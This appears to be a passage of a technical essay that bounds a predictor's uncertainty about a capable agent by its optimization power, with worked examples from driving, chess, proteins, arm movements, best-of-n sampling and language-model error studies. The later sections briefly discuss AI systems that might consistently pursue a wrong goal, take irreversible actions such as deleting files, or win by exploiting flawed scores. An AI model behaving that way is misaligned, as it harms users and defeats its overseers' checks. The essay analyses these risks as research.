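Suppose a hundred visitors each get a lift from a friend in a different city. We write down each friend's list of turns, shuffle the lists and hand them out again. Left turns are as common as before, but nearly every driver now has directions for the wrong city. *Measuring Optimization Power* discusses a similar shuffle, in which the letters of a book are randomly reordered without changing their frequencies, and how many reorderings it would take to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

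Let *A* be the actions, *M* the facts the predictor lacks, *p*₁ the agent's chance of success, and *p*₀ the chance of success after shuffling. We can relate these to the predictor's uncertainty with a simple derivation from textbook facts.

The mutual information between the actions and the missing facts, *I*(*A*;*M*), equals the KL divergence of the real combinations of actions and facts from the shuffled ones. Someone who sees both the turns and the city map can therefore distinguish real drives from shuffled ones to the extent that *I*(*A*;*M*) is large. Now suppose they see only whether the car arrived. The *data-processing inequality* states that throwing away detail can never make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence either shrinks or stays the same. What remains is the divergence between a success chance of *p*₁ and one of *p*₀. Finally, learning the missing facts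 can't remove more uncertainty about the actions than the predictor had to begin with. So

$$H(A) \;\ge\; I(A;M) \;\ge\; p_1\log_2\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\log_2\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

If the agent always succeeds, the last expression becomes log₂(1/*p*₀), its optimization power over the shuffled baseline. A predictor's uncertainty about such an agent's actions must be at least this large. Luck may affect the outcome, as long as the same actions in the same circumstances have the same chance of success before and after shuffling. We also have to check that *p*₁ is higher than *p*₀, because the expression is also positive for an agent that does worse than its shuffled copy.

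Vinge's principle left open how many bits of uncertainty must remain, and the inequality gives a minimum. A predictor could always act on its own forecasts, as the randomized player does, so *p*₀ can't be higher than the best chance the predictor would have in the agent's place. Someone who would beat a given opponent at most one time in 1,000 must therefore have at least 10 bits of uncertainty about the moves of a player who is certain to beat that opponent. Over a game of 40 moves, that minimum averages only a quarter of a bit per move, so a weak player could forecast most of a champion's moves quite well.

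### The airport drive again

Suppose only one sequence of the ten turns leads to the airport. A shuffled driver gets all ten right one time in 1,024, so the action entropy and the optimization power are both 10 bits. They are equal because every turn the visitor was unsure about affects whether the driver reaches the airport.

Suppose instead that only two of the turns matter, and the friend picks the other eight by tossing a coin. The visitor's action entropy and the simple gap are both still 10 bits. But a shuffled driver arrives one time in four, so the optimization power is only 2 bits. The other 8 bits come from turns that don't affect whether the car arrives. The timing of the indicator adds nothing to the optimization power either, because shuffling it never stops the car from arriving.

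Entropy and optimization power can also differ when every turn matters. Suppose there are twenty turns, and the visitor correctly gives the usual direction a 90% chance at each. Each turn has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the drive has 9.4 bits. The shuffled driver matches the correct route at a given turn if both take the usual direction or both take the unusual one, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. The probability of matching at all twenty turns is 0.82²⁰, or 1.9%, so the optimization power is 5.7 bits.

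| Drive | Action entropy | Shuffled driver's chance | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten even turns, all matter | 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Ten even turns, two matter | 10 bits | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |
| Twenty turns forecast at 90%, all matter | 9.4 bits | 1.9% | 5.7 bits |

In the last case, the 3.7 bits are missing because the shuffled driver succeeds mostly on easy days, not because of idle variety. 78% of its successes come on days when the correct route has no unusual turns. Averaging over all days hides how badly it does on the difficult ones. The optimization power is therefore a lower bound on the visitor's uncertainty, but we can't calculate one from the other.

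### Earlier limits and an earlier shuffle

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a similar limit for control systems. They compare a controller that observes the system it controls with one that acts blindly. If *X* is the system's initial state and *C* is the controller's state, the reductions in the system's entropy satisfy

$$\Delta H_{\text{observing}} \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;C)$$

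Each bit of information the controller gathers therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. Their simplest example amounts to a coin under a cup, equally likely to show heads or tails. The controller can turn the coin over or leave it alone. Without looking, it cannot reduce the 1 bit of uncertainty. Looking provides 1 bit of information, which lets it make sure the coin shows heads. Our inequality also gives 1 bit, since shuffling the decisions would reduce the chance of heads from 1 to 1/2.

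Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* adds a sensor that is sometimes wrong. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it provides 0.53 bits of information, the coin ends up heads 90% of the time, and the coin's entropy falls by 0.53 bits. Our inequality again gives 0.53. A sensor that is always wrong provides a full bit, and the coin always ends up tails. Entropy is equally low whether success or failure is guaranteed, which is one reason to score the chance of success instead.

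Their comparison also differs from shuffling. Both use actions that are independent of the system's state, but their limit uses the *best* blind strategy, and they prove that random choice never improves on the best fixed action. In the drive with twenty turns, a visitor who always went the usual way would arrive 12% of the time, far more often than the shuffled driver. The longer paper specifies that the blind term must be the largest possible reduction from *any* starting distribution, because an observation changes the distribution the next action works on.

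The closest published precedent for the shuffled baseline is Kolchinsky and Wolpert's *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018). To separate information that matters to a system from mere correlation, they scramble the correlations between the system and its environment and ask whether the system becomes worse at staying in existence. Rocks moved between fields last as long as before, but birds that remember where they hid food are more likely to die if we move them to other forests.

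They also scramble correlations partially, to find the smallest amount of information that would keep the system just as well off. In one example, a system has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings but needs only 1 bit, which of two places contains food. In another, food is in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle, knowing where the food is. The agent has 2.32 bits of information, but it can reach the three middle places without moving, so only 1.37 bits matter. Under their rules, a fully scrambled agent would still eat 76% of the time, because it always eats when the food is in the middle three places and eats two times in five otherwise. The optimization power is therefore 0.40 bits. Partial scrambling captures much of what a single success rate misses, but it requires a model of the system that we can rerun with its knowledge altered.

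### Pinball, a random opponent and a thermostat

Twelve bounces on Heninger's simplified pinball table add about 28 bits of uncertainty. On a real table the ball ends up in the hole, so the simple gap is also about 28 bits. But a ball with randomized bounces ends up there too, so *p*₁ and *p*₀ are both 1 and the optimization power is zero. Touchette and Lloyd show that when every available action lets small errors grow, a controller has to gather at least as many bits at each step as the growing errors add. Steering the ball on Heninger's table would therefore take at least 2.3 bits of information per bounce.

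The random opponent also scores zero, even if we assume its goal was to lose, because shuffling its moves doesn't change its chance of winning or losing.

The thermostat gets a high score. Suppose the room needs heating in each hour of the day with probability 1/2, independently of other hours, and a single wrong hour takes it out of range. An observer without a thermometer has 24 bits of uncertainty about the heater's schedule that day. A random schedule would keep the room in range one day in 2²⁴, so the optimization power is 24 bits a day. For comparison, suppose Kasparov beats Mr. G 90% of the time, and a randomized player using the observer's forecasts would beat him one time in 1,000. The inequality then gives 8.5 bits for the game, out of the observer's 120 bits of uncertainty about the moves.

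So the inequality excludes the pinball and the random opponent but still ranks the thermostat above Kasparov. It treats all missing knowledge alike, whether the observer lacks a temperature reading or can't see why a chess sacrifice works.

### Missing facts and inferior reasoning

We can separate these by giving the predictor the agent's evidence and measuring the uncertainty again. The thermometer readings and the switching rule reduce the observer's uncertainty about the heater from 24 bits to zero. If all ten turns matter, a street map and time to read it remove the visitor's 10 bits as well, so none of this uncertainty was Vingean. If only two turns matter, 8 bits remain after the visitor reads the map. These come from the friend's coin tosses, so no amount of intelligence would remove them.

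To get the Vingean part, we therefore take the uncertainty that remains when the predictor has the agent's evidence, and subtract what would remain if the predictor also reasoned as well as the agent. Both steps matter in poker, for example. Suppose a beginner has 30 bits of uncertainty about a professional's bets over an evening, and 18 bits after seeing the professional's cards. Another professional who saw the same cards might still have 10 bits, because good players sometimes bluff at random on purpose. Of the beginner's 30 bits, 12 then came from not knowing the cards, 10 came from deliberate randomness, and 8 were Vingean.

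Kapelko discusses the opposite worry, that an ideal optimizer should be perfectly predictable because it always acts rationally. The proposed answer is that an observer would need the agent's entire past experience to predict it. But if that experience were enough, the observer's uncertainty would come from missing facts, as with the thermostat. A smarter agent should remain hard to predict even for an observer who has seen the same data.

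Abel and colleagues argue that no one can measure agency objectively, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues much the same about goal-directedness. Vingean uncertainty also depends on the predictor, so a report of "8 bits" should specify what the predictor knew, how long they had to think, and whose reasoning we used for comparison.

### Why chess breaks the derivation

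In chess, the missing facts are mostly the merits of the moves, which follow from rules the predictor already knows. A fully coherent predictor, whose probabilities obey all the laws of probability and logic, would assign probability 1 to every mathematical truth. For such a predictor, *M* contains nothing unknown, so *I*(*A*;*M*) is zero, shuffling changes nothing, and no Vingean uncertainty remains. Any other uncertainty is about Kasparov rather than chess, such as which of two winning moves he prefers or when he will blunder.

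Standard information theory assumes this kind of predictor, which can lead to odd results. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules and a short training algorithm. What it learned takes up megabytes, but by the usual definitions it acquired almost no information, because everything it learned already followed from a short description.

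They propose a *time-bounded entropy* for predictors with limited computing. Among all forecasting programs that run within a time limit, they pick the one whose length plus average surprisal is smallest, and they use its average surprisal as the entropy. This can be much larger than ordinary entropy for the output of a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long string by a fixed rule. The string's ordinary entropy is at most the length of the seed, but its time-bounded entropy is nearly the string's full length if the generator is good enough. The generator's computation creates this extra uncertainty for the limited predictor without adding any information to the seed.

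Factoring is a purer example than chess. Suppose an agent receives the product of two secret primes, each with 1,000 binary digits, and must print the smaller one. The predictor sees the same product and can multiply but can't factor a number that large. They have about 990 bits of uncertainty about what the agent will print, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of primes of that size. If they trust the agent, they are almost certain that the answer will be correct, and they can check it with one multiplication. Since they have all of the agent's evidence and the answer involves no chance, a coherent predictor in their position would have no uncertainty, so all 990 bits are Vingean.

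The same example shows why the inequality is only a guide for real predictors. No facts are missing, so the ordinary mutual information between the answer and the missing facts is zero, but a guess from the predictor's forecast would succeed about one time in 2⁹⁹⁰. Applied here, the inequality would require zero to be at least 990. Its derivation assumes that a single coherent set of probabilities covers the actions, the facts and the outcome, and the predictor doesn't have one. Finzi and colleagues prove that this incoherence can be unavoidable. If a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, no efficient model that predicts it well in the easy direction can also satisfy Bayes' theorem.

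Even the simple gap becomes ambiguous, because the total number of bits can depend on whether the predictor forecasts the moves or the final position first. A coherent predictor needs the same total in either order, but Finzi and colleagues found a difference when they trained language models on records of online chess games in both orders. The models given the position first had higher time-bounded entropy, because the final position follows easily from the moves, whereas recovering the moves from the position is hard. The difference disappeared when the models were trained with little computing power, presumably because they learned only superficial patterns in either order.

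A weaker version of the inequality holds for any predictor, however confused. If the agent succeeds, its sequence of actions is one of the successful sequences, so the predictor can't have given it a higher probability than all of them together. The surprisal of what the agent did is therefore at least log₂(1/*q*), where *q* is the chance that a random draw from the same forecasts would have succeeded on that occasion. For an agent that always succeeds, the average surprisal over many occasions is then at least log₂(1/*p*₀). But we have to measure both quantities, rather than rely on the predictor's own idea of how surprised they will be or how well the randomized player would do.

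Logical induction offers a way to treat the merits of chess moves as uncertain facts after all. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016) to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes it as a prediction market in which a share in a statement pays a dollar if a theorem prover eventually proves it. Prices can reflect some logical relations between statements before the statements themselves are proved. If the prover has shown that two statements can't both be true, one share in each is worth at most a dollar in total, even if nobody knows which to bet on. The probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, even if neither has a proof.

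"The bishop sacrifice wins" could then have a reasonable probability before anyone had worked out the consequences, which is what a weak player watching Kasparov needs. However, the method's guarantees concern the long run, as the market considers more and more statements. They don't establish how good its prices are for one chess position after an hour of computing, so they don't make the guide a theorem about a particular game.

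### When success is nearly certain

Suppose we find a predictor whose forecasts we can trust and remove the effects of missing facts and coin tosses. We'd like the number to keep rising as agents get stronger. But for a given shuffled baseline, the right-hand side of the inequality can't exceed log₂(1/*p*₀), and it gets close to this ceiling quickly. These are the figures for the ten turns that all matter:

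| Agent's chance of arriving | Bits over the shuffled baseline |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.00 |
| 90% | 8.53 |
| 99% | 9.82 |
| 99.9% | 9.98 |
| 99.99% | 10.00 |

An agent that fails one time in 10,000 is a hundred times more reliable than one that fails one time in 100, but it scores only 0.18 bits more. Two chess programs that always beat a weak player may differ enormously in strength, but their results against that player can't show the difference. Their scores might still differ, because the predictor's forecasts, and therefore *p*₀, may differ between them. For example, if one program has an unfamiliar style, forecasts of its moves may be vaguer and the shuffled copy may win less often, which would give that program a higher score without it being any stronger.

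We could raise the ceiling with a harder task, such as a stronger opponent, or with a finer ranking that rewards a quicker win. Either would make *p*₀ smaller and harder to measure. If a randomized player wins one game in a million, we would expect to play about a million games before seeing a win, and ranking stronger agents would take even more games. The predictor's uncertainty also has a ceiling. Someone who can no longer tell which moves a strong program will play can do no better than give all 30 legal moves the same probability. Their uncertainty will then be 4.9 bits per move for that program and for every stronger one.

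## Controlled experiments: proteins, hand movements and language models

If a randomized player wins one chess game in a million, it would take about a million games to see it win once. A single test tube can hold trillions of random molecules, so chemists can measure much smaller probabilities by sampling from a real baseline. Experiments on hand movements and language models also use repeated samples, but far fewer.

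### Proteins from a random library

In 2003 the biologist Jack Szostak proposed that we measure the complexity of a working molecule by how rarely a random molecule works as well. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) develops this idea, called *functional information*, and defines it as

$$I(E) = -\log_2 F(E)$$

where *F*(*E*) is the share of all possible sequences that perform some function at least to degree *E*. This is the formula for optimization power, with a baseline in which every sequence is equally likely. One example is a ten-letter message that would bring the fire department to Main Street, such as FIREONMAIN. If about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible strings would work, the message is worth 37 bits. (The chapter gives 36, which seems to be a slip.)

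Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A chain of 80 has 20⁸⁰ possible sequences, so specifying one takes about 346 bits. For *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), Anthony Keefe and Szostak made 6 × 10¹² random chains of this length and looked for any that bound to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Each chain stayed attached to the RNA that encoded it, so they could easily read the sequences of the chains that bound. They repeatedly selected the chains that stuck to a column containing ATP and copied them. After eight rounds, 6.2% of the resulting library bound to the column, and it included four new ATP-binding proteins that seemed unrelated to each other or to any known protein.

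*Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) reports Keefe and Szostak's estimate that about one random chain in 10¹¹ would bind ATP, which is 36.5 bits. Dividing the four proteins by the size of the library gives one in 1.5 × 10¹², or 40.4 bits, so the published estimate presumably allows for binders lost during selection. *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* gives roughly one in 10¹² for the same experiment, or 39.9 bits. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of 15 but by only 4 bits, so a rough measurement can look precise when expressed in bits.

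There is also some doubt about what the experiment measured. Brem notes that the attached RNA seems to have helped the proteins from the first eight rounds bind. If so, 10¹¹ random chains without the RNA might not contain any that work.

The score depends on how tightly we require the molecule to bind. For RNA that binds to GTP, a close relative of ATP, binding ten times as strongly requires about 10 more bits, so such sequences are about a thousand times rarer. Keefe and Szostak also improved their proteins by introducing mutations and selecting again. The best, clone 18-19, bound ATP at least a thousand times more strongly than it bound other molecules of the same type. The 36.5-bit figure doesn't apply to this clone, because the clone came from further optimization. If its score is much above 42 bits, we couldn't measure it with a library of 6 × 10¹² chains, because we would expect none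 of them to be that good.

Raising the threshold doesn't always raise the score smoothly. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* also reports tests of random computer programs in Avida, a simulation of evolving digital organisms. Across ten million programs of 300 instructions each, the counts of how many times each program carried out a certain logical operation had gaps, including one just above 48 and another just above 58. The paper suggests that programs can do the task in several unrelated ways, each with a maximum count. When the threshold passes one of these maximums, a whole class of programs stops qualifying at once.

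Changing the library also changes the score. In another experiment, about one in 10⁸ random chains of 50 amino acids could embed itself in a cell membrane and block the uptake of an antibiotic, a score of 26.6 bits. Some RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions occur about once in 10¹² or 10¹³ random sequences, a score of 40 to 43 bits, according to *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* We can't tell from these figures which molecule is the greater achievement, because the baselines and the tasks both differ.

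Adding possibilities can lower the score as well as raise it. When Armstrong's printer could handle twice as many digits, printing a zero scored twice as many bits. In Avida, random programs of four instructions or fewer never do anything useful, but about one in a thousand random programs of around a hundred instructions can perform at least one operation, so doing this scores only about 10 bits. A longer program has more room for a working piece of code, and the instructions around it often do no harm.

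The protein library is a good baseline, but it has no agent that thinks and no predictor whose forecasts we can score. It still shows how misleading the simple gap can be. Suppose a predictor knows that the selected protein binds ATP and considers every ATP-binding sequence equally likely. The predictor then has 346 − 36.5 ≈ 309 bits of uncertainty about the sequence and none about whether it binds. If we raise the threshold until suitable sequences are a thousand times rarer, the optimization power rises by about 10 bits and the gap falls by the same amount.

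### Steady hands and varied joints

The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein observed that a blacksmith's hammer follows a more consistent path from swing to swing than the blacksmith's body does. This looks like the Vingean pattern of predictable results and unpredictable steps. But *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance* (Martin, Reimann and Schöner, 2019) points out that Bernstein assumed we can directly compare variation in the hammer's position with variation in the body's posture. The simple gap has a similar problem when we describe actions in finer detail than outcomes.

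*Uncontrolled-manifold analysis*, which dates from 1999, avoids this by measuring both kinds of variation in joint angles. Someone repeats a movement many times, and we record how far their joint angles deviate from the average on each attempt. We then split each deviation into a part that moves the hand and a part that changes the posture without moving the hand. The "uncontrolled manifold" is the set of all postures that put the hand in the same place. We divide the variance of each part by the number of independent directions it covers, then take the ratio of the second result to the first. A ratio above 1 means that the joints vary more, per direction, in ways that don't move the hand than in ways that do.

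As an example with invented numbers, suppose the result we care about is the direction of the forearm on a table, which is the sum of the shoulder and elbow angles. Each angle has a standard deviation of 1 degree, but they tend to compensate for each other, with a correlation of −0.8. In the plane of the two angles, the variance is then 1.8 along the axis that keeps the forearm's direction the same and 0.2 along the axis that changes it. The ratio is 9, so if the angles are normally distributed, we have ½ log₂ 9, or 1.58 bits, more uncertainty along the first axis than along the second.

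We can also create a shuffled baseline by combining the shoulder angle from one attempt with the elbow angle from another. Shuffling breaks the link between the joints and raises the standard deviation of the forearm's direction from 0.63 to 1.41 degrees, so the link makes the direction more consistent. If success means getting within 1 degree of the average direction, shuffling lowers the success rate from 89% to 52%, and the inequality from the previous section gives 0.44 bits.

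Both numbers depend on how we describe the arm. If we measure the forearm's direction relative to the table, instead of its angle relative to the upper arm, the same movements give a ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and a difference in uncertainty of only 0.66 bits. Shuffling the two angles then has no effect on the result, because the forearm's direction is now one of the angles we shuffle. *Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis* uses uncontrolled-manifold analysis as its main illustration of this kind of problem.

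The basic finding is still very common. When people stand up from a chair, for example, their joints vary mostly in ways that don't affect the body's centre of mass, though not mostly in ways that keep the head at the same height. *Synergies reciprocally relate end-effector and joint-angles in rhythmic pointing movements* found more harmless variation than harmful variation in every condition of a pointing task. However, Martin and colleagues found several ways to produce the effect. They compared three people's pointing movements with those of a model arm, and added random noise to different parts of the model. Noise in the commands from the brain could produce the effect, as could noise in the muscles combined with imperfect control of the limb. A third cause was that the model adjusted its commands to fit the arm's actual posture whenever this made no difference to the position of the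 hand.

The ratio also doesn't measure how predictable the variation is. Mangalam and Stergiou (2026), in *Same geometry, different dynamics*, simulated a three-joint arm wobbling around a fixed posture, with 200 trials for each kind of wobble. The deviations at each moment were independent of earlier ones in one version and tended to persist in another. The average ratios were practically the same, 8.50 and 8.72, although earlier deviations help to forecast later ones only in the second version. In their example of a single trial, the correlation between one moment and the next was −0.05 for the first kind of noise and 0.26 for the second. A correlation of 0.26 would reduce a predictor's uncertainty by only 0.05 bits per moment, if we ignore the longer history. Slower drifts could make the reduction much larger without changing the ratio.

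Researchers are still testing the assumptions behind the method. De and Latash (2026), in *Stability of movement by a multi-element system*, asked people to keep the total force of four fingers constant for 55 seconds, sometimes without seeing how well they were doing. The forces drifted and fluctuated both in directions that changed the total and in directions that didn't, so the difference between "controlled" and "uncontrolled" directions is a matter of degree.

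Uncontrolled-manifold analysis comes closer than the protein experiments to measuring the gap, because it compares variation in actions with variation in results in the same units. But it measures how much a movement varies, not how well a less capable observer can forecast it. The blacksmith's skill also doesn't involve outthinking anyone. A sensor on each joint would remove most of the uncertainty about the movement, as a thermometer does for the thermostat.

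### Keeping the best of sixteen answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give many different answers to the same question. In *best-of-n* selection, we draw *n* answers, score each one and keep the highest-scoring one. The baseline is a single answer from the same model. We can sample this baseline as often as we like, and we know exactly how strong the selection is.

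As before, let *T* be the baseline probability of a result at least as good as the one achieved, and suppose there are no ties, so that *T* for one random answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of *n* has a *T* above *t* only if all *n* answers do, which has a probability of (1 − *t*)ⁿ. The average optimization power is therefore

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{1}{\ln 2}\int_0^1 \frac{P(T \le t)}{t}\,dt
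&= \frac{1}{\ln 2}\int_0^1 \frac{1-(1-t)^n}{t}\,dt \\
&= \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

For *n* = 16, the sum in brackets is 3.38, so the average is 4.9 bits.

We can also measure how far the selection moves the distribution of answers. It makes an answer with tail probability *t* exactly *n*(1 − *t*)ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. With 16 samples, the very best answer becomes 16 times as likely, while a middling one becomes 2,048 times *less* likely. The KL divergence from the baseline is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers we keep:

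$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log_2 n - \frac{n-1}{n \ln 2}$$

For *n* = 16, this is 4 − 1.35, or 2.6 bits.

| Answers sampled | Average optimization power | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 | 3.01 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 16 | 4.88 bits | 2.65 bits |
| 64 | 6.84 bits | 4.58 bits |
| 256 | 8.84 bits | 6.56 bits |

The average score exceeds the divergence mostly because an average performance scores 1.44 bits anyway. The remaining 0.79 bits of the difference come from luck. If we kept only answers from the top sixteenth of the baseline, the divergence would be exactly 4 bits and the average score 5.44 bits, again a difference of 1.44. But the best of 16 answers is in the top sixteenth only 64% of the time, and its score varies more from round to round, with a standard deviation of 1.82 bits compared with 1.44 for a single answer. Unusually lucky rounds raise the average score,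 but the divergence can't exceed 4 bits because no answer ever becomes more than 16 times as likely.

The divergence also measures how much worse a predictor does by not knowing about the selection. Suppose the model has a million equally likely answers, each with a different score. A predictor who doesn't know the scores has 19.9 bits of uncertainty, whether or not anyone is selecting. One who knows all the scores and that we keep the best of 16 has 17.3 bits. The difference is the 2.6 bits we calculated. As *n* increases, the second predictor becomes more certain of both the answer's quality and the answer itself, whereas Vingean uncertainty requires the predictor to become less certain of the answer.

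The first predictor's extra uncertainty is Vingean if the scores measure whether mathematical proofs are correct and the predictor can read the proofs but can't check them. It isn't Vingean if the scores come from someone's secret taste in poetry.

We have calculated optimization power for the *score*, which may not be what we want. Suppose the score is the true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 answers will score 2.5 above average, but its true quality will be only 1.25 above average, because half the apparent gain is error. If we still choose the answer by score but measure optimization power by true quality, the average falls from 4.9 to about 3.6 bits.

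In this case more selection always helps, though by less than it seems to. But suppose one answer in a thousand is worthless and still gets the highest score. The highest-scoring answer will be one of these 1.6% of the time when it is picked from 16 answers, and 63% of the time when it is picked from 1,000. Past some point, more selection makes the chosen answer worse, even though the average optimization power by score keeps rising, from 4.9 bits with 16 answers to 10.8 bits with 1,000.

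Keefe and Szostak's experiment may have been a mild case of this. They wanted proteins that bind ATP, but the column selected anything that stuck to it, including proteins that seem to have needed help from their RNA. So they made the final proteins without the RNA and tested those. We need a separate test like this whenever we want to infer ability from a score under selection.

### How well a goal predicts a mouse

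Best-of-*n* selection produces behaviour from a known goal, whereas MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start with behaviour and ask how well a goal predicts it. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in treating a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict what it does.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at either the left or the right end. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. We first need to say what the goal "get the cheese" would lead us to expect. A perfect mouse would always succeed, but we don't want to assume that the mouse is perfect. So for every possible success rate, we take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. We then choose whichever of these predicts the real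 mouse best, and compare it with guessing at random:

$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\text{success rates}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P_{\text{goal}}(\text{actions})}{P_{\text{random}}(\text{actions})}\right]$$

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". For this mouse, the best prediction is an 80% chance that it goes towards the cheese. The uncertainty about its choice falls from 1 bit to 0.72, so the MEG is 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and give 0.19.) A mouse that always finds the cheese gets the maximum of 1 bit. So does one that always avoids it, unless we add a minus sign for behaviour that does worse than chance.

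Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the MEG, because the calculation already covers every level of competence, so the measure avoids one of the earlier problems with utilities. The MEG is also zero when the agent can't affect the goal. In the airport drive with ten turns, a friend who always arrives has a MEG of 10 bits if every turn matters and 2 bits if only two do. Both values equal the friend's optimization power over a baseline of random turns, however the friend chooses the turns that don't matter.

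MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares. An agent had to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff, while the wind sometimes blew it a square too far towards the edge. As they made the agent act at random more often, its MEG fell towards zero. In a second test, the agent acted optimally, but they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four squares along each of two sides. Its MEG for that target fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But when they let a neural network search for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour, the MEG stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the real one did.

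This freedom to choose the goal can cause trouble if we allow goals about the actions themselves. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation then gets the highest possible score, just as the random chess player did when a critic claimed that it wanted the exact moves it made. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. They also warn that two almost identical agents can get very different scores if a single early choice leads them into different parts of the world.

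MEG is high when knowing an agent's goal lets us predict its actions, whereas Vingean uncertainty means that we know the goal and still can't predict them. The same agent can have high MEG and leave us with Vingean uncertainty, because the two involve different predictors. To calculate a chess champion's MEG, we would have to know how good every move is for winning, and a predictor who knew that would play perfect chess. A weak player who knows only that the champion wants to win can't make the same predictions. We could therefore estimate Vingean uncertainty by comparing how well a strong predictor and a weak one can predict the same moves from the same goal. MacDermott and colleagues did not do this, and their method requires running many different policies in the agent's environment, which may be impractical outside small environments.

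### Consistent and random errors in language models

If a capable AI system fails, will it consistently pursue the wrong goal, or will it just behave erratically? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to answer this by asking language models the same questions many times, usually at least 30. They split the error into a consistent part, called *bias*, and a random part, called *variance*:

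$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

*Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, questions about AI safety and repairs to real software. The commercial models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

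In every task and model they tested, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions produce more erratic answers, so they split the attempts at each question into those longer than usual for that question and those shorter. The longer attempts were still much more incoherent, though the two groups were about equally accurate.

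The results for larger models were mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more accurate on every group of questions. Their errors were less incoherent than smaller models' errors on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger of these networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

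A more capable model can have a higher incoherence even though its results are easier to predict. In the software tasks, the error is the squared difference between the results of a set of tests and a perfect score. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test 20% of the time. The error is 0.8, of which 0.16 is variance, so the incoherence is 20%. If a better model passes 90% of the time, the error is 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so the incoherence is 90%. For a single test, the incoherence always equals the pass rate. But the better model's result has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, compared with 0.72 for the weaker model's, so we shouldn't compare models by incoherence alone. This arithmetic doesn't explain why longer attempts were more incoherent, since they were about as successful as shorter ones.

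Random errors are also easier to remove. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options over up to 32 answers at a time. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging 16 answers would remove 47% of the total error and reduce the incoherence from 50% to 6%. Averaging works for questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as deleting a file.

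They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence is limited, because their tasks had clear right answers and they believed the training objectives matched what people wanted. They acknowledge that a badly chosen training objective could produce errors that become more consistent as models improve. For open-ended questions about safety, they could measure how much the answers varied but not how far the answers were from a correct one.

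The study measures how much results vary, not whether anyone can predict the steps that led to them, so it doesn't measure the predictability gap. But repeated sampling can help us measure that gap. By running the model many times from the same point and calculating the entropy of what it does, we can estimate how much of a predictor's uncertainty comes from the agent's randomness. If a predictor forecasts the model's next step from the model's full input, any average surprisal above that entropy comes from the predictor's own failure to anticipate the model.

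## Records of games and of AI systems in use

Chess websites keep records of enormous numbers of games, with every move, the result and both players' ratings. We can use these records to estimate how uncertain a predictor is about the moves and about the result, even though nobody can put a chess player back in the same position hundreds of times, as researchers can with a language model.

### What a rating lead is worth in bits

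Arpad Elo devised the rating system for chess in the United States in the 1950s. Club players typically have ratings from 1200 to 1800, masters from 2200 and grandmasters from 2500. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, give the formula for the weaker player's expected score. For a stronger player who leads by *d* points, it becomes

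$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 400 means 0.91, and a lead of 800 means 0.99. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, or 3.3 bits, and an 800-point lead to odds of 100 to 1, or 6.6 bits. Each extra bit takes about 120 points.

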